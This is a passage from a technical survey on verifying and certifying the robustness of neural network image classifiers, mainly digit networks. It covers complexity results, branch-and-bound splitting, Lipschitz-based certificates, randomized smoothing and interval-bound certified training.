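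A better algorithm would run in time f(d) · Nᶜ, where N is now the length of the description, f can be any function, and the power c is the same for every d. Extra inputs could still add a lot of time, but they would not make the time grow faster with the size of the network. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. One example is deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output, which takes time (d+1)ᵈ · n^O(1), where n^O(1) is a fixed power of n.

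Verification is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d, which would require a running time where the power of the network's size does not depend on d. Froese and colleagues show this using a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined. Each point has one of k colours, and the task is to find k points, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. They convert the graph into a network with one hidden layer whose output is positive for some input exactly when such points exist. The number of inputs grows only in proportion to k, so a fixed-parameter tractable method for verification would give one for the graph problem, with k in place of d, and such a method is very unlikely to exist.

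The graph problem is W[1]-hard, and researchers believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. W[1] is the lowest level of a hierarchy (W[1], W[2] and so on) defined using logic circuits. Each level's number is the most gates with three or more inputs allowed on any path through the circuit. Froese and colleagues proved that verifying a network of ℓ layers is W[ℓ − 1]-hard, so each added layer raises the level by one.

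Froese and colleagues needed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to estimate the best possible running time. Under this hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list of three-term conditions holds. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent of n must grow at least in proportion to d for networks of any fixed depth, and at least in proportion to ℓ for any fixed number of inputs. Froese and colleagues call listing the regions essentially optimal because its exponent, (ℓ−1)d, grows at these rates, but a method with half that exponent would still be consistent with their result.

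Deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if they can have any number of layers. Estimating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is also hard.

### What they leave open for trained networks

These worst-case results rely on networks built from graphs, and training on handwritten digits does not necessarily produce similar ones. For two of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, the solver settled most images without splitting any neuron, although each image had 784 inputs.

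The hard problem also covers the whole input space, while robustness concerns only a small box around one image. For a network without bias terms, restricting the problem to a box around zero doesn't make it easier. Shrinking the input towards zero shrinks the output by the same factor, so if any input gives a positive output, some input inside the box does too, however small the box is. This argument doesn't apply to a box around a digit, where the network's behaviour may be simpler.

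The formula also greatly overestimates the worst case for digit networks. For a network with d = 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 200 neurons (ℓ = 3), n^((ℓ−1)d) is about 10³⁶⁰⁸, even if n counts only the neurons in one layer. But the 400 neurons have only 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, on-off combinations. When a network has more pixels than neurons, the number of neurons determines the worst case.

The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network represents its function. Ferlez and colleagues verify two-level lattice networks, which compute several linear functions, take the minimum within each group of them, and output the largest of these minima. Such networks can represent any function that a ReLU network computes. Because the linear functions can be read directly from the weights, verification takes time polynomial in the number of neurons. In tests on these networks, their tool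 was 400 to 1,900 times faster than general verifiers. They did not study how to convert an ordinary network to this form, and a converted digit network might be enormous.

### Splitting pixels or splitting neurons

A verifier can split the set of allowed images directly. It halves the range of one input, which gives two smaller boxes, and bounds the margin on each. Every neuron's range is no wider in the smaller boxes, so the bounds improve. If the true margin is positive everywhere, enough splits will prove it, even with simple interval arithmetic.

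Halving every input's range once gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes for five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶, for a 784-pixel digit. A verifier may need far fewer, because it halves one range at a time and discards each box as soon as its bound is positive. But each cut tightens the bounds less when there are more inputs. If all of a first-layer neuron's weights have the same size, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2d), where d is the number of inputs. That is 10 per cent for five inputs and 0.06 per cent for 784. Splitting on an unstable neuron instead removes that neuron's relaxation error, however many inputs there are.

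Bunel and colleagues compared splitting inputs with splitting neurons on 188 questions about collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Their best method, BaBSB, tries splitting the range of each input, computes a quick bound for each split and makes the most useful one. It answered 98.4 per cent of the questions within one hour, while Reluplex, which splits neurons, answered 79.3 per cent within two hours. Most of BaBSB's advantage came from choosing splits well and recomputing every neuron's range after each split. Splitting inputs instead of neurons mattered less, since a simpler method that always halves the widest input range did only slightly better than one that splits neurons and uses equally good bounds.

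On a digit classifier with two convolutional layers, 1,226 ReLUs and 784 inputs, the input-splitting method BaBSB solved some of the easier problems but did much worse than a mixed-integer solver. The perturbation budgets ran from 0.11 to 0.14. Trying a split on every pixel is slow, and pixels are only a small part of what a verifier could split in a large network.

Splitting neurons was not enough to succeed either. Four neuron-splitting methods, including Reluplex, solved none of the easier problems within 100 seconds. BaBSR performed best overall. It scores all unstable neurons in a single backward pass and uses loose ranges that take little compute. The methods differ in their bounds as well as in what they split, so the experiment does not measure the effect of input splitting alone.

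*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) kept this division, splitting inputs for collision avoidance and neurons for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because neuron splitting works better when there are many inputs. The maximum number of cases that neuron splitting can produce does not depend on image size. The paper's tool saves time when a network's weights change slightly, for instance after rounding, by starting from the splits that worked on the original network. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on the image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the collision-avoidance networks.

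Input splitting can perform poorly even on networks with few inputs. Bunel and colleagues built networks from two identical halves and subtracted one half's output from the other's, so that the result was always the same positive constant. These networks had only 5, 10 or 25 inputs, yet the two input-splitting methods were the worst of those tested. The outputs of the halves cancel exactly, but a relaxation that bounds each neuron separately can fail to capture this, and narrowing the input ranges reduces the resulting error only gradually.

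### More pixels, more unstable neurons

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a first-layer neuron's weighted sum can move by ε‖w‖₁ in either direction, where w stands for its weights. For the random weights before training, which follow a bell curve with variance 1/d, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d, so the half-width of the neuron's range is about

0.8ε√d

and grows with the image just as the damage from an attack does. The sum for the unaltered image does not grow in this way. Its typical size is the root-mean-square pixel value, whatever the number of pixels. MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.131 and a standard deviation of about 0.308, which gives √(0.131² + 0.308²) = 0.335.

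The neuron is unstable if its sum for the unaltered image is closer to zero than the half-width. With ε = 0.01, no added constants, and no allowance for the limits of the pixel range, the bell curve gives these shares:

| Inputs | Half-width | Unstable (%) | Unstable neurons out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 | 4 | 8 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 9 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 19 | 38 |
| 784 | 0.223 | 50 | 99 |
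| 3,136 | 0.447 | 82 | 164 |

Increasing the number of inputs from 25 to 784 raises the share of unstable units from about 10 to 50 per cent. The number of possible on-off combinations of these units rises from 2¹⁹, about half a million, to 2⁹⁹, about 6 × 10²⁹. To keep the share at about 10 per cent with 784 pixels, ε would have to fall to 0.0018, less than half a grey level. Larger weights would not change the shares, because they increase the half-width and the typical sum by the same factor.

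Clipping helps on real digits because it halves the range of a blank or fully inked pixel. If every pixel were blank or fully inked, the share for 784 pixels would be about 26 per cent instead of 50.

The choice of norm matters more. As with attacks, a fixed ℓ2 budget has about the same effect at every image size, so the share of unstable neurons in the first layer does not grow with the image unless the budget also grows.

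In a convolutional network, extra pixels add neurons but do not widen the range of each first-layer neuron, because a neuron with a 4 × 4 filter has 16 inputs however large the image is. Enlarging a digit from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels quadruples the number of first-layer neurons. In the convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues verified, that number would rise from 3,136 to 12,544. If the unstable share stayed the same, the number of unstable neurons in that layer would also quadruple.

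This calculation assumes random weights, and training can greatly reduce the number of unstable neurons. At ε = 0.1, the calculation predicts that nearly all 200 first-layer neurons of a digit network are unstable, even with clipping. The adversarially trained network, with two layers of 200 neurons, averaged only 55 unstable neurons out of 400 at the same ε.

### Reducing digits to a few numbers

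Bunel and colleagues also designed an experiment, PCAMNIST, to find out what makes verification hard. They used principal component analysis to give each network only the digit's coordinates along the directions in which digits vary most. Each network classified the digit as odd or even.

The standard network had 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons. From there they changed one property at a time:

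- the number of inputs, from 5 to 784
- the number of neurons per layer, from 10 to 100
- the number of layers, from 2 to 7
- the margin by which the statement to verify was true or false

The statement to verify was that the score for "odd" never exceeds the score for "even" by more than a chosen amount. Changing this amount changed the margin. The statement covered the whole input domain, whereas a robustness certificate covers only small changes to one image. Each method had two hours per problem on one processor core.

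Problems with more inputs or wider layers took longer. A small margin also made a problem much harder, whether the statement was true or false. The trends were similar for almost all the methods, which suggested to Bunel and colleagues that some problems are intrinsically hard. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that no method solved more than half of the problems.

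The table shows each network's number of inputs, its accuracy, and the largest number of regions its first layer could produce.

| Inputs | Test accuracy (%) | Largest possible number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.30 | 68,406 |
| 10 | 96.09 | 7.1 million |
| 25 | 98.69 | 33.6 million |
| 100 | 98.77 | 33.6 million |
| 500 | 98.84 | 33.6 million |
| 784 | 98.64 | 33.6 million |

More inputs can make the problem harder by increasing the number of regions, but only up to 25 inputs, the number of neurons in the first layer. Any increase in difficulty beyond that must have another cause, such as wider ranges or differences between the trained networks. Instability is probably not the main cause either, since most neurons can switch over the whole input domain even when there are few inputs.

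This evidence is thin because it comes from only 27 networks, with just one for most settings, and Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Still, 25 inputs were enough to match the accuracy of all 784, and networks with 10 and 100 neurons per layer had the same test accuracy, 95.75 per cent. For this simple task, many of the inputs and neurons that make verification harder added nothing to accuracy.

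### Certificates in a compressed space

Even if a few numbers describe a digit well enough, verification has to account for changes to the pixels, because those are what an attacker changes. Suppose a classifier first reduces the image to 25 coordinates, each a weighted sum of 784 pixels with weights whose squares add up to 1. Changing every pixel by ε can then move a coordinate by up to 28ε, or up to about 22ε if the weights follow a bell curve. With bell-curve weights and ε = 0.1, a coordinate can move by about 2.2 in each direction.

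A verifier can enclose all the allowed changes to an image in a 25-dimensional box and soundly certify the whole box. Halving every side once then gives 34 million boxes, instead of the 10²³⁶ produced by halving the range of each of the 784 pixels. The neurons' ranges do not get narrower, however, because the verifier now sums over many pixels to compute the coordinates' ranges instead of doing so in the network's first layer. A bound that treats the coordinates as independent can even be looser, since the box contains combinations of coordinates that no allowed image produces.

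A different approach is to verify only images that a generative model can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for networks that steer a simulated car from camera images:

1. They trained a variational autoencoder on images from a driving simulator. Its encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into an image.
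2. They labelled each list with the driving action that went with its image and enclosed the lists for each action in a convex shape.
3. They joined the decoder to the controller, which gave a single network that leads from the short list to a steering command.
4. They used α,β-CROWN to check that every list inside a shape led to an acceptable command.

To cover disturbances such as brightness changes, rotation and motion blur, they retrained the autoencoder on images altered in these ways and repeated the check. They report that verification was efficient and scaled well. Another advantage, they say, is that people can relate the shapes to driving actions.

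The method reduces the number of inputs but adds all the neurons of the decoder, some of which will be unstable. It therefore saves time only if the decoder is easy enough to bound. The certificate also covers only images that the decoder can produce, which for digits would leave out an important kind of attack. Melamed and colleagues traced part of the vulnerability of digit networks to directions in which digits hardly vary, and an autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce changes in those directions.

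### Tests on larger images

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, tested a complete verifier on images of three sizes. Their networks have no ReLUs and instead multiply weighted sums of the pixels together, so the scores are polynomials in the pixel values. Because there are no ReLUs to split, the verifier always halves the widest pixel range.

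To bound the margin g on a box, it adds a term that makes the function convex, so that gradient descent can find the true minimum:

g(x) + α[(x₁ − l₁)(x₁ − u₁) + … + (x_d − l_d)(x_d − u_d)]

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits of pixel i's range, and α has to be large enough to cancel the downward curvature of g. When each range has width 2ε, each product lies between −ε² and 0, so the bound is too low by at most αdε², which is proportional to the number of pixels d and to the square of ε. This is probably why a method that splits pixel ranges can handle large images when ε is small.

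The table gives the reported times in seconds for a small network of degree 2, using the new verifier and Gurobi. The last column gives times for a convolutional network of degree 4, using the new verifier at somewhat larger budgets.

| Images | Inputs | ε | Degree 2, new verifier | Degree 2, Gurobi | Degree 4, new verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.0073 | 1.76 | 16.6 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.0016 | 1.03 | 328 | 275 |
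| STL10 | 27,648 | 0.0016 | 5.06 | out of memory | 2,481 |

On the degree-2 networks, Gurobi took 20 times as long for CIFAR-10 as for MNIST, while the new verifier took less time for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. Gurobi has to store a coefficient for every pair of pixels, about 760 million for an STL10 image. The new verifier avoids this by using the way the network builds its polynomial. Much of Gurobi's slowdown therefore came from its method rather than from the extra inputs alone.

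On the degree-4 networks, verification time did rise with every increase in image size, from 50 to 2,481 seconds, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the extra pixels. The images also changed from digits to photographs, and the budgets for the photographs were smaller. The networks differed in accuracy too, classifying 98.6 per cent of the digits correctly but only 38.1 per cent of the STL10 images.

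### How well the two counts predict verification time

Tjeng and colleagues' networks all had 784 inputs but differed greatly in verification time, so the number of inputs is a poor guide to how long a given digit network will take to verify. The number of unstable neurons predicts this time better, though only roughly. The margin probably matters too, since even a loose bound can prove an image robust if its margin is large. In the PCAMNIST experiment, the margin had a clear effect when the network's size was held constant.

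Each case can also take longer to solve on a larger network. Bunel and colleagues needed 0.17 seconds to solve one linear program for the convolutional network with 1,226 ReLUs, and more than 2 seconds for the version with 4,804. Searching the same number of cases would take over ten times as long on the larger network.

The half-width formula gives a reason to expect fully connected networks to have more unstable neurons as images grow, if the training and ℓ∞ budget stay the same. None of these experiments tested this directly by enlarging the images, keeping the data, budget and training fixed, and counting the unstable neurons. It is therefore still unknown how much of the √d factor remains in a network trained to resist attacks.

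## Certificates from slope limits and from random noise

Two kinds of certificate avoid the search over unstable neurons. One uses a limit on how steeply the scores can change as the image changes, and the other uses a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Both give a radius around a digit, usually in the ℓ2 norm, within which the answer cannot change.

### From a slope limit to a safe radius

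Let L be the network's Lipschitz constant or any larger number, so that an ℓ2 change of size r to an image never moves the list of ten scores by more than Lr, also measured in the ℓ2 norm. The margin falls fastest when the true digit's score drops and one wrong digit's score rises by the same amount. The squares of these two changes can add up to at most L²r², so each change is at most Lr/√2 and the margin falls by at most √2 Lr. It therefore stays positive as long as

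r < margin / (√2 L)

With a margin of 2.7 and L = 1, the digit is safe against any ℓ2 change smaller than 1.91, but with L = 50 the safe radius is only 0.038. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, points out that a large margin is no evidence of robustness unless L is known and small. Even with a small L, if training ignores the margin, the certificates are correct but their radii are close to zero.

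### Why multiplying layer norms is loose

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is intractable for general networks, so the usual method bounds it by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. A ReLU never moves two inputs further apart, so it contributes a factor of 1.

The product of the spectral norms is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged.

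The product can also be exact. In the two-neuron network with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the first layer multiplies the length of every vector by √2 and the output weights contribute another factor of √2, so the margin's slope is at most 2. At x₁ = x₂ = 0 the margin is 2.5, which guarantees a safe radius of 2.5/2 = 1.25. No larger radius is safe, because the margin reaches zero at x₁ = 1.25, x₂ = 0.

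Ordinary training does not produce layers that align this well. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) calculated a product of about 54,000 for an ordinarily trained convolutional MNIST network. The steepest change in the margin they found by searching over pairs of images was 140 per unit of distance, so the true constant lies between these figures. Near individual test digits, the steepest change they found averaged only 17.

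With a limit of 54,000 on the margin's slope, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of 0.0002. The method therefore certified none of the test digits for an ordinary network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, even though the network was 96.9 per cent accurate under PGD attack.

One remedy is to compute a slope limit that holds only near the image being certified. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes such local limits, which raised the mean certified radius to 6.14 times what a trivial bound gave. The certified radius can't extend beyond the region used to compute the limit, because the limit may not hold outside it. A local limit also has to be recomputed for every image, whereas a global limit is computed only once.

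### Training for a small constant

Leino and colleagues instead trained networks to have a small global limit. Their GloRo Nets add an eleventh output to the ten scores. If digit j has the highest score, the extra output is

max over i ≠ j of [ sᵢ + ε Kᵢⱼ ]

where Kᵢⱼ limits the slope of the difference between scores i and j. This is the highest level, relative to the winner, that a rival could reach within the budget. If the winning score is still higher, the image is certified. If the extra output is higher, the network declines to certify.

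Training treats the extra output as an eleventh class that is never correct. The network can therefore lower its loss by increasing the margins or by making its layers less steep. Because the slope limit comes from the weights alone, certifying a digit after training takes a single pass through the network.

The best GloRo Nets also replace ReLU with MinMax, which sorts the outputs of each pair of neurons by size. Sorting preserves the variation among negative inputs that ReLU discards, so a network with a small Lipschitz constant can keep more of its useful slope.

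The table gives Leino and colleagues' comparison on MNIST. The networks in the last three columns were trained for an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, except the one with ordinary training.

| Training | Certified at 0.3 (%) | Clean (%) | Under PGD at 1.58 (%) | Certified at 1.58 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0 |
| Wong and Kolter's linear bound | 94.0 | 88.1 | 67.9 | 44.5 |
| Local slope limits (BCP) | 84.7 | 92.4 | 65.8 | 47.9 |
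| Orthogonal layers (BCOP) | – | 98.8 | – | 56.7 |
| GloRo with ReLU | 94.6 | 92.8 | 67.0 | 51.9 |
| GloRo with MinMax | 95.7 | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 |

Several figures come from the methods' original papers, which used different networks and settings, so small differences mean little. Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every vector, so each has a spectral norm of exactly 1 and no steepness penalty is needed. The network with these layers classified more clean digits correctly than the GloRo Net but had a lower certified accuracy.

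For the MinMax network trained at 1.58, the slope limit was 2.3 and the steepest change found by search was 1.9, so the product of norms was nearly exact. But near typical test digits, the steepest change found averaged only 0.8. The global limit may therefore be too loose for many digits, which could explain part of the 19-point gap between accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy.

In principle, using a global limit need not weaken certification. Leino and colleagues proved that if local limits certify a finite set of images for one classifier, another classifier exists that gives the same answers on those images and whose global limit certifies them all. The second classifier's score is proportional to the distance from a suitable boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves a similar result for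 whole decision boundaries, showing that any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce has some implementation that slope limits certify exactly. Neither proof shows that training will find such a network, or that multiplying its layer norms would give a tight limit on its slope.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reports beating the best previous certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.58 by 7.5 per cent, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), a constrained MNIST network had a certified slope limit of 9.8 and an accuracy of 97.1 per cent, compared with 140.6 and 96.5 per cent for an unconstrained one. For the same margin, the lower limit would make the safe radius about 14 times as large, but constraining the slope can also shrink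 the margin.

GloRo training is still in use. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a GloRo-trained digit network with 98.40 per cent accuracy. A slope-based check certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, though the network may have misclassified some of them. Such checks take milliseconds per image, but rounding in the network's arithmetic can invalidate their certificates.

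### Distance neurons for the ℓ∞ norm

Leino and colleagues found that the product of layer norms is loose when the layers' norms are measured in ℓ∞. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) avoids the product by changing the neuron. Instead of taking a weighted sum of its inputs, each neuron measures how far they are from a stored list of numbers w:

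u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

If every pixel changes by at most ε, this distance also changes by at most ε. The same bound then applies to each later layer, including the final scores. The true digit's score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so the safe ℓ∞ radius is half the margin, regardless of the network's depth or the number of pixels.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, proved that a two-layer network of this kind can be certifiably robust on every image in a suitable dataset. The network has one hidden neuron per image, which stores that image. Each digit's score is minus the distance to the nearest stored image of that digit. Any two MNIST images of different digits differ by more than 0.738 in at least one pixel, so every stored image has a margin of at least 0.738 and a safe radius of at least half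 that, 0.369. The proof does not cover new digits. By contrast, earlier work had found a three-point dataset on which interval arithmetic can never certify an ordinary network perfectly at the largest possible budget.

These networks are hard to train because the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the input furthest from its stored value, so the gradient is zero for all the others. Training therefore starts with a smoother distance, the ℓp norm with p = 8, and gradually raises p to 1,000.

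However, the smoother neurons are much steeper. A layer with d inputs can enlarge an ℓ∞ change by up to a factor of d^(1/p). For a digit network with five layers and 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer, the combined limit is about 165 at p = 8 and 1.04 at p = 1,000. A large margin early in training, when p is small, therefore does not indicate safety. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained mainly on cross-entropy at first, then shifted to a loss that rewards margins above a chosen threshold.

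Their networks reached the following accuracies on MNIST:

| ε (ℓ∞) | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.93 | 98.03 | 97.95 |
| 0.3 | 98.56 | 94.73 | 93.20 |

At ε = 0.1, only about 8 images in 10,000 survive the attack but are not certified. At ε = 0.3, the certified accuracy is close to the 93.10 per cent that an ordinary network achieved with the best bound-based training in the comparison.

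### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing makes no assumptions about the network's layers. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies with the original network, and returns the most common answer. The classifier defined by this vote is called the smoothed classifier, and the original network is called the base network.

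Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can move before the vote could change. If the base network gives the leading answer with probability at least p_A, and any other answer with probability at most p_B, the vote is constant within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If the runner-up is assigned all the remaining probability, 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and 99 per cent of noisy copies of a 7 are classified as "7". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, no ℓ2 change smaller than 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 can alter the vote. With only 90 per cent agreement, the radius falls to 0.64.

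The formula reverses Sutton and colleagues' calculation of how often noise would cross a flat boundary at a known distance. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry an image across, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If 1 per cent of copies cross, the boundary must be 2.33σ away. An attacker who moves the image that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues proved that if 99 per cent of copies stay on the original side, no other shape of boundary lets a smaller move change the majority vote. They also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the two probabilities alone.

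### What the vote guarantees

The certificate covers only the vote, and the base network may still misclassify the digit after a tiny change. To get the guarantee, a user has to classify many noisy copies of each image.

The certificate is also statistical, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely answer, then 100,000 more to estimate its probability. From the second count they calculated a lower limit on p_A that is wrong at most 0.1 per cent of the time. In the example, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies were read as "7", using this limit instead of 0.99 would reduce the radius by only about 0.02. But the chance of error applies to each image, so a test on 10,000 digits could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

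The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies the maximum is 2.5σ, so using a hundred times as many copies raises the maximum by only about half. Adding more noise raises it in proportion to σ but makes the digits harder to read.

Leino and colleagues list certified accuracies for smoothing on MNIST of 97.4 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 and 59.1 per cent at 1.58. GloRo did slightly worse at the smaller radius and slightly better at the larger one, and its certificates do not depend on sampling. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds with GloRo and more than ten hours with smoothing.

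Smoothing is most useful for networks too large for other methods. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence had worked at that scale.

### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

An ℓ2 certificate also implies an ℓ∞ certificate, but with a much smaller radius. If all 784 pixels change by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is 28ε. A certified ℓ2 radius of 1.58 therefore guarantees the prediction only against changes of up to 1.58/28 ≈ 0.056 per pixel, or about 14 grey levels. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 would require ℓ2 radii of 2.8 and 8.4. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing could certify a radius of 8.4 only if σ were at least 2.2, more than twice the full pixel range.

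A certificate for an ℓ∞ budget also holds for an ℓ2 budget of the same size, because no single pixel can change by more than the ℓ2 norm of the whole change. The distance network with 93.20 per cent certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 therefore has at least that certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. GloRo, trained for the ℓ2 norm, reached 95.7 per cent at the same ℓ2 budget.

Converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ can understate a network's robustness. The two-neuron network is safe up to 1.25 in both norms at the origin. Because it has two inputs, the conversion divides its ℓ2 radius by √2 and certifies only 0.88 in ℓ∞.

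### How smoothing radii shrink with dimension

A different kind of noise might seem likely to give better ℓ∞ certificates. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the gain is limited. They considered any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently for each of d pixels with standard deviation σ. If the two leading answers have probabilities p₁ ≥ ½ and p₂, no certificate based only on these probabilities can exceed an ℓp radius of

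σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · [1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂]

For p = 2 the exponent of d is zero, so the limit does not depend on the number of pixels. For the ℓ∞ norm the limit shrinks as 1/√d, the same rate as the radius obtained by converting Cohen and colleagues' ℓ2 certificate.

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixels. Independent noise changes this sum by about σ√d, but an attacker who raises every pixel by ε changes it by εd. A change of a few times σ/√d per pixel is therefore enough to change the vote's outcome.

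For a digit with σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 1.16/28 ≈ 0.042. The upper limit for every kind of noise covered is 0.126, only three times as large. Noise spread evenly over a cube has a limit of only 2√3σ/d ≈ 0.0022, even though it seems a natural match for an ℓ∞ budget.

Whether larger images get weaker certificates depends on what the extra pixels contain. Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images tolerate more noise. If a 56 × 56 digit is made by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, averaging each block halves the noise. Doubling σ then makes the digit no harder to read, and it doubles the ℓ2 radius while leaving the ℓ∞ radius unchanged.

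Kumar and colleagues found a related effect on CIFAR-10 photographs at 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side. With σ fixed at 0.12, the certified radii grew with resolution even for ℓp norms with p > 2, because the base network classified the larger noisy images more reliably. They considered this comparison artificial, since people usually choose high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail. When they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the radii for those norms fell almost as fast as the power of d in the formula.

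Their limit leaves some room for better methods. A certificate could use more information than the two probabilities. The noise could also depend on the image instead of following the same distribution at every pixel, an approach Kumar and colleagues recommended developing.

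## Training digit networks so that they can be certified

An adversarially trained digit network can withstand nearly every attack and still be too hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on PGD images at ε = 0.1. It classified 98.97 per cent of the test digits correctly under AutoAttack, but a complete verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Another network with the same layers reached a certified accuracy of 98.52 per cent through certified training, which includes a bound in the loss. Certified training usually lowers accuracy on clean digits slightly but makes the proofs far easier.

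### Turning a bound into a loss

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image that an attack finds, but a worse image may exist. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, or an estimate of one. For each wrong digit j, a fast verifier computes a number mⱼ such that the margin against j cannot fall below mⱼ on any allowed image. Training then minimises

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), with the sum over the nine wrong digits

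L is the cross-entropy loss computed with the guaranteed margins instead of the actual ones. The actual margins are never smaller, so L is at least as large as the loss on any allowed image. If L is below log 2, every guaranteed margin mⱼ is positive and the image is certified.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, computed the margins with interval arithmetic. For each training digit, training with interval bound propagation (IBP) works as follows:

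1. Propagate the pixel ranges through the network to get a range for each score.
2. Take the lowest possible score for the true digit and the highest possible score for each wrong one.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on these worst scores and adjust the weights to lower it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only three possible digits and that their scores range from 4 to 8 for "7", the true digit, from 2 to 5 for "1", and from −1 to 3 for "9". The worst scores are 4, 5 and 3, so the guaranteed margins of "7" over "1" and "9" are −1 and 1, and the worst-case loss is log(1 + e + e⁻¹), or about 1.41. If every score were in the middle of its range, the loss would be about 0.09. Training can lower the worst-case loss by moving the ranges apart or by making them narrower.

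Bounding each score separately in the last layer makes the bound on the margin between them looser than necessary. Suppose a hidden neuron's output h lies between 0 and 2, and the scores are 3h + 1 for the true digit and 2h for a wrong one. The lowest true score is 1 and the highest wrong score is 4, so the separate bounds give a worst-case margin of 1 − 4 = −3. But the margin is h + 1, which is at least 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtracted one score's weights from the other's before applying the interval rule, which gave a small but consistent improvement.

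Starting at the full budget does not work well. For an untrained network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, a budget of 0.1 gives each score a half-width of about 140, so L starts at around 280. One easy way to lower it is to shrink the weights until all ten scores are equal, which gives a loss of log 10, about 2.3, for every image and teaches the network nothing. Gowal and colleagues began with ε = 0, where L is the ordinary loss, and raised ε slowly. They found this schedule necessary. They also minimised a weighted sum,

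κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × L

and lowered κ from 1 to ½ during training, which gave a better balance between clean and certified accuracy.

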